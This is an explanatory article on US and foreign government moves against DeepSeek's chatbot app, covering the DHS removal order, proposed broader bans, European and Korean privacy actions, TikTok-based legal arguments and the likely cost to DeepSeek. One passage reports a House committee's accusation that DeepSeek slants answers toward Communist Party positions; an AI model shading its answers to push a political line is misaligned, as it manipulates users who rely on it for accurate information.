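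The widest ban is the Homeland Security order to remove DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) explains that the order is based on a 2018 law on government procurement security and does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek. The order exempts national security systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

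Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. If the 60 days began on 24 July, the date of the order, they ended four weeks before the order became public in October.

An agency can easily delete an app from its phones, but as Udinmwen pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026), products that other companies have built on DeepSeek are much harder to track. For example, an agency may have bought a customer-service program without knowing which model generates its answers.

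### Proposals for a wider ban

Officials have considered going further since DeepSeek first became popular. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that they were discussing banning DeepSeek from American app stores and limiting how cloud companies could offer its models. In April, the New York Times reported that administration officials were debating whether to bar Americans from using DeepSeek's services altogether.

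Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already proposed to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. His proposal included criminal penalties, and critics pointed out that someone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights could in principle go to prison. Congress did not take up the bill that year.

The idea returned in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. According to Axios, parts of the administration again wanted to make it harder for American companies to use Chinese AI. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) said that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce, and that critics expected a ban to stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quoted Chinese experts who attributed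 the push to fear of losing a technological monopoly and said it would not halt China's progress.

Officials were also considering milder measures at the time, including purchasing restrictions and security warnings. The Homeland Security order, dated four days after the Axios report, is one such measure. Another is the plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their own websites. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

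### What happened in other countries

Privacy regulators acted against DeepSeek's app before American security officials did. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, though people who had already installed it could still open it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

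South Korea got a better result by negotiating. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in early February 2025. Its privacy commission then persuaded the company to suspend new downloads from 15 February while it fixed its privacy practices. The website and existing copies of the app kept working. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data abroad without their consent and had passed their prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing. DeepSeek stopped passing on the prompts, revised its privacy policy and returned to the Korean app stores on 28 April.

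In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek either to meet European conditions for sending data to China or to withdraw its app from Germany. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Platforms must review such reports but can decide for themselves whether to remove the content. The app was still in both German stores in the following weeks.

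DeepSeek changed its behaviour only in South Korea, where the regulator offered it a way to return to the app stores. A permanent ban on national security grounds would give the company no such reason to improve its privacy practices. But a better privacy policy would not satisfy an American official whose main concern is that Beijing can demand the data regardless.

### The security case

The main argument for removing DeepSeek's app concerns the data it collects. People tell chatbots about their health, work and legal troubles, and often paste in whole documents. DeepSeek stores this information in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Homeland Security warned that prompts from government employees or contractors "could produce actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes.

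The app has also had ordinary security flaws. The order cites research by NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps, which found in February 2025 that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data without encryption and protected other data with an obsolete method. A week earlier, the security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories that was open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz reported it. Flaws like these expose users to criminals as well as to the Chinese state, but a company can fix them, so they justify a temporary suspension better than a permanent ban.

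There is no public proof that Chinese intelligence has used DeepSeek's data. The Supreme Court did not require such proof in the TikTok case. It found that Congress had reasonably inferred from the evidence that China might use the app's data, and said that judges should give such predictions substantial deference.

### The free-speech objection

Americans have a constitutional right to receive information, including from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. DeepSeek's American users could rely on this right, though DeepSeek probably could not, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

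Much would depend on the government's reasons. A law that restricts speech because of its message must pass strict scrutiny, a test the government usually fails. The TikTok law faced an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, because the court accepted that Congress would have passed it to protect users' data alone. The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The majority did not decide whether that reason was acceptable. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, openly doubted the manipulation argument: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

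The House China committee has accused DeepSeek of slanting its answers towards Communist Party positions. A lawyer for DeepSeek's users could quote that accusation as evidence that a ban was really meant to suppress political opinions. The government would have a stronger case if it relied only on concerns about user data.

The court also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling. Its reasoning relied on TikTok having 170 million American users and collecting a wide range of data, which could include a user's whole contact list. DeepSeek has far fewer American users, although what people type into it may reveal more about them than the videos they watch on TikTok.

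DeepSeek's open weights would probably help the government defend a ban on its app in court. Beeler blocked the WeChat ban partly because Chinese-speaking Americans had no good substitute. Americans who lost DeepSeek's app could still use the same model on an American company's servers, so a ban on the app alone would restrict little speech while keeping their data out of China. A ban that also covered the weights would be much harder to defend, because running them on an American computer sends DeepSeek no data.

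### What DeepSeek would lose

How much a ban would cost DeepSeek depends on whether it covers only the stores or all of the company's services:

| Way of using DeepSeek | If Apple and Google remove the app | If Commerce bans DeepSeek's services |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the app | Stops on iPhones; Android users can install it from elsewhere | DeepSeek may no longer offer it |
| A copy already on a phone | Works, but without updates from the store | DeepSeek may no longer support it |
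| The website | Works | Illegal for DeepSeek to offer, but hard to block |
| Paid access for software developers | Works | Illegal, and American payment companies would refuse to handle it |
| The model on an American company's servers | Works | Depends on how Commerce words the ban |

The United States has no general system for blocking foreign websites, so even the wider ban would depend partly on DeepSeek's cooperation. A company that wanted to keep its other foreign business might well comply, as Kaspersky did.

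DeepSeek would lose users and the data they provide. Its privacy policy lets it use conversations to improve its models, and English-language conversations are useful for a company that wants to compete abroad. But it would still have users in the rest of the world, and it can create its own practice problems for coding and mathematics.

It would lose little money, because the app is free. DeepSeek published a rare set of figures for one day at the end of February 2025, covering the app, the website and paid access for developers. If it had charged for every token at R1's prices, it would have taken in $562,027 that day. It said that its real revenue was substantially lower, partly because the app and the website cost nothing to use. Suppose that Americans accounted for a tenth of the use. The most that DeepSeek could then have lost in a year is:

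$562,027 × 10% × 365 ≈ $20.5 million

Use has grown since then, but the amount is tiny beside the $12 billion or more that DeepSeek was raising in October 2026.

Removing the app would also leave DeepSeek with all of its chips and free a few of them. On that day in 2025, the company used an average of about 1,814 H800s to answer all of its users. If it had lost a tenth of those users, it could have used about 181 of those chips for other work. That is a small gain, but DeepSeek is still short of computing power, so losing users who pay nothing would help it train models.

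American companies that host DeepSeek's models would probably pick up some of its former users. DeepSeek would earn nothing from those users, but its models would stay in use, and programmers would keep building products around them. Beijing, rather than Washington, may end this. In October 2026, a week before the Homeland Security order became public, Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. If those restrictions covered open weights, Americans could keep the DeepSeek models they had already downloaded but might not get the next one.
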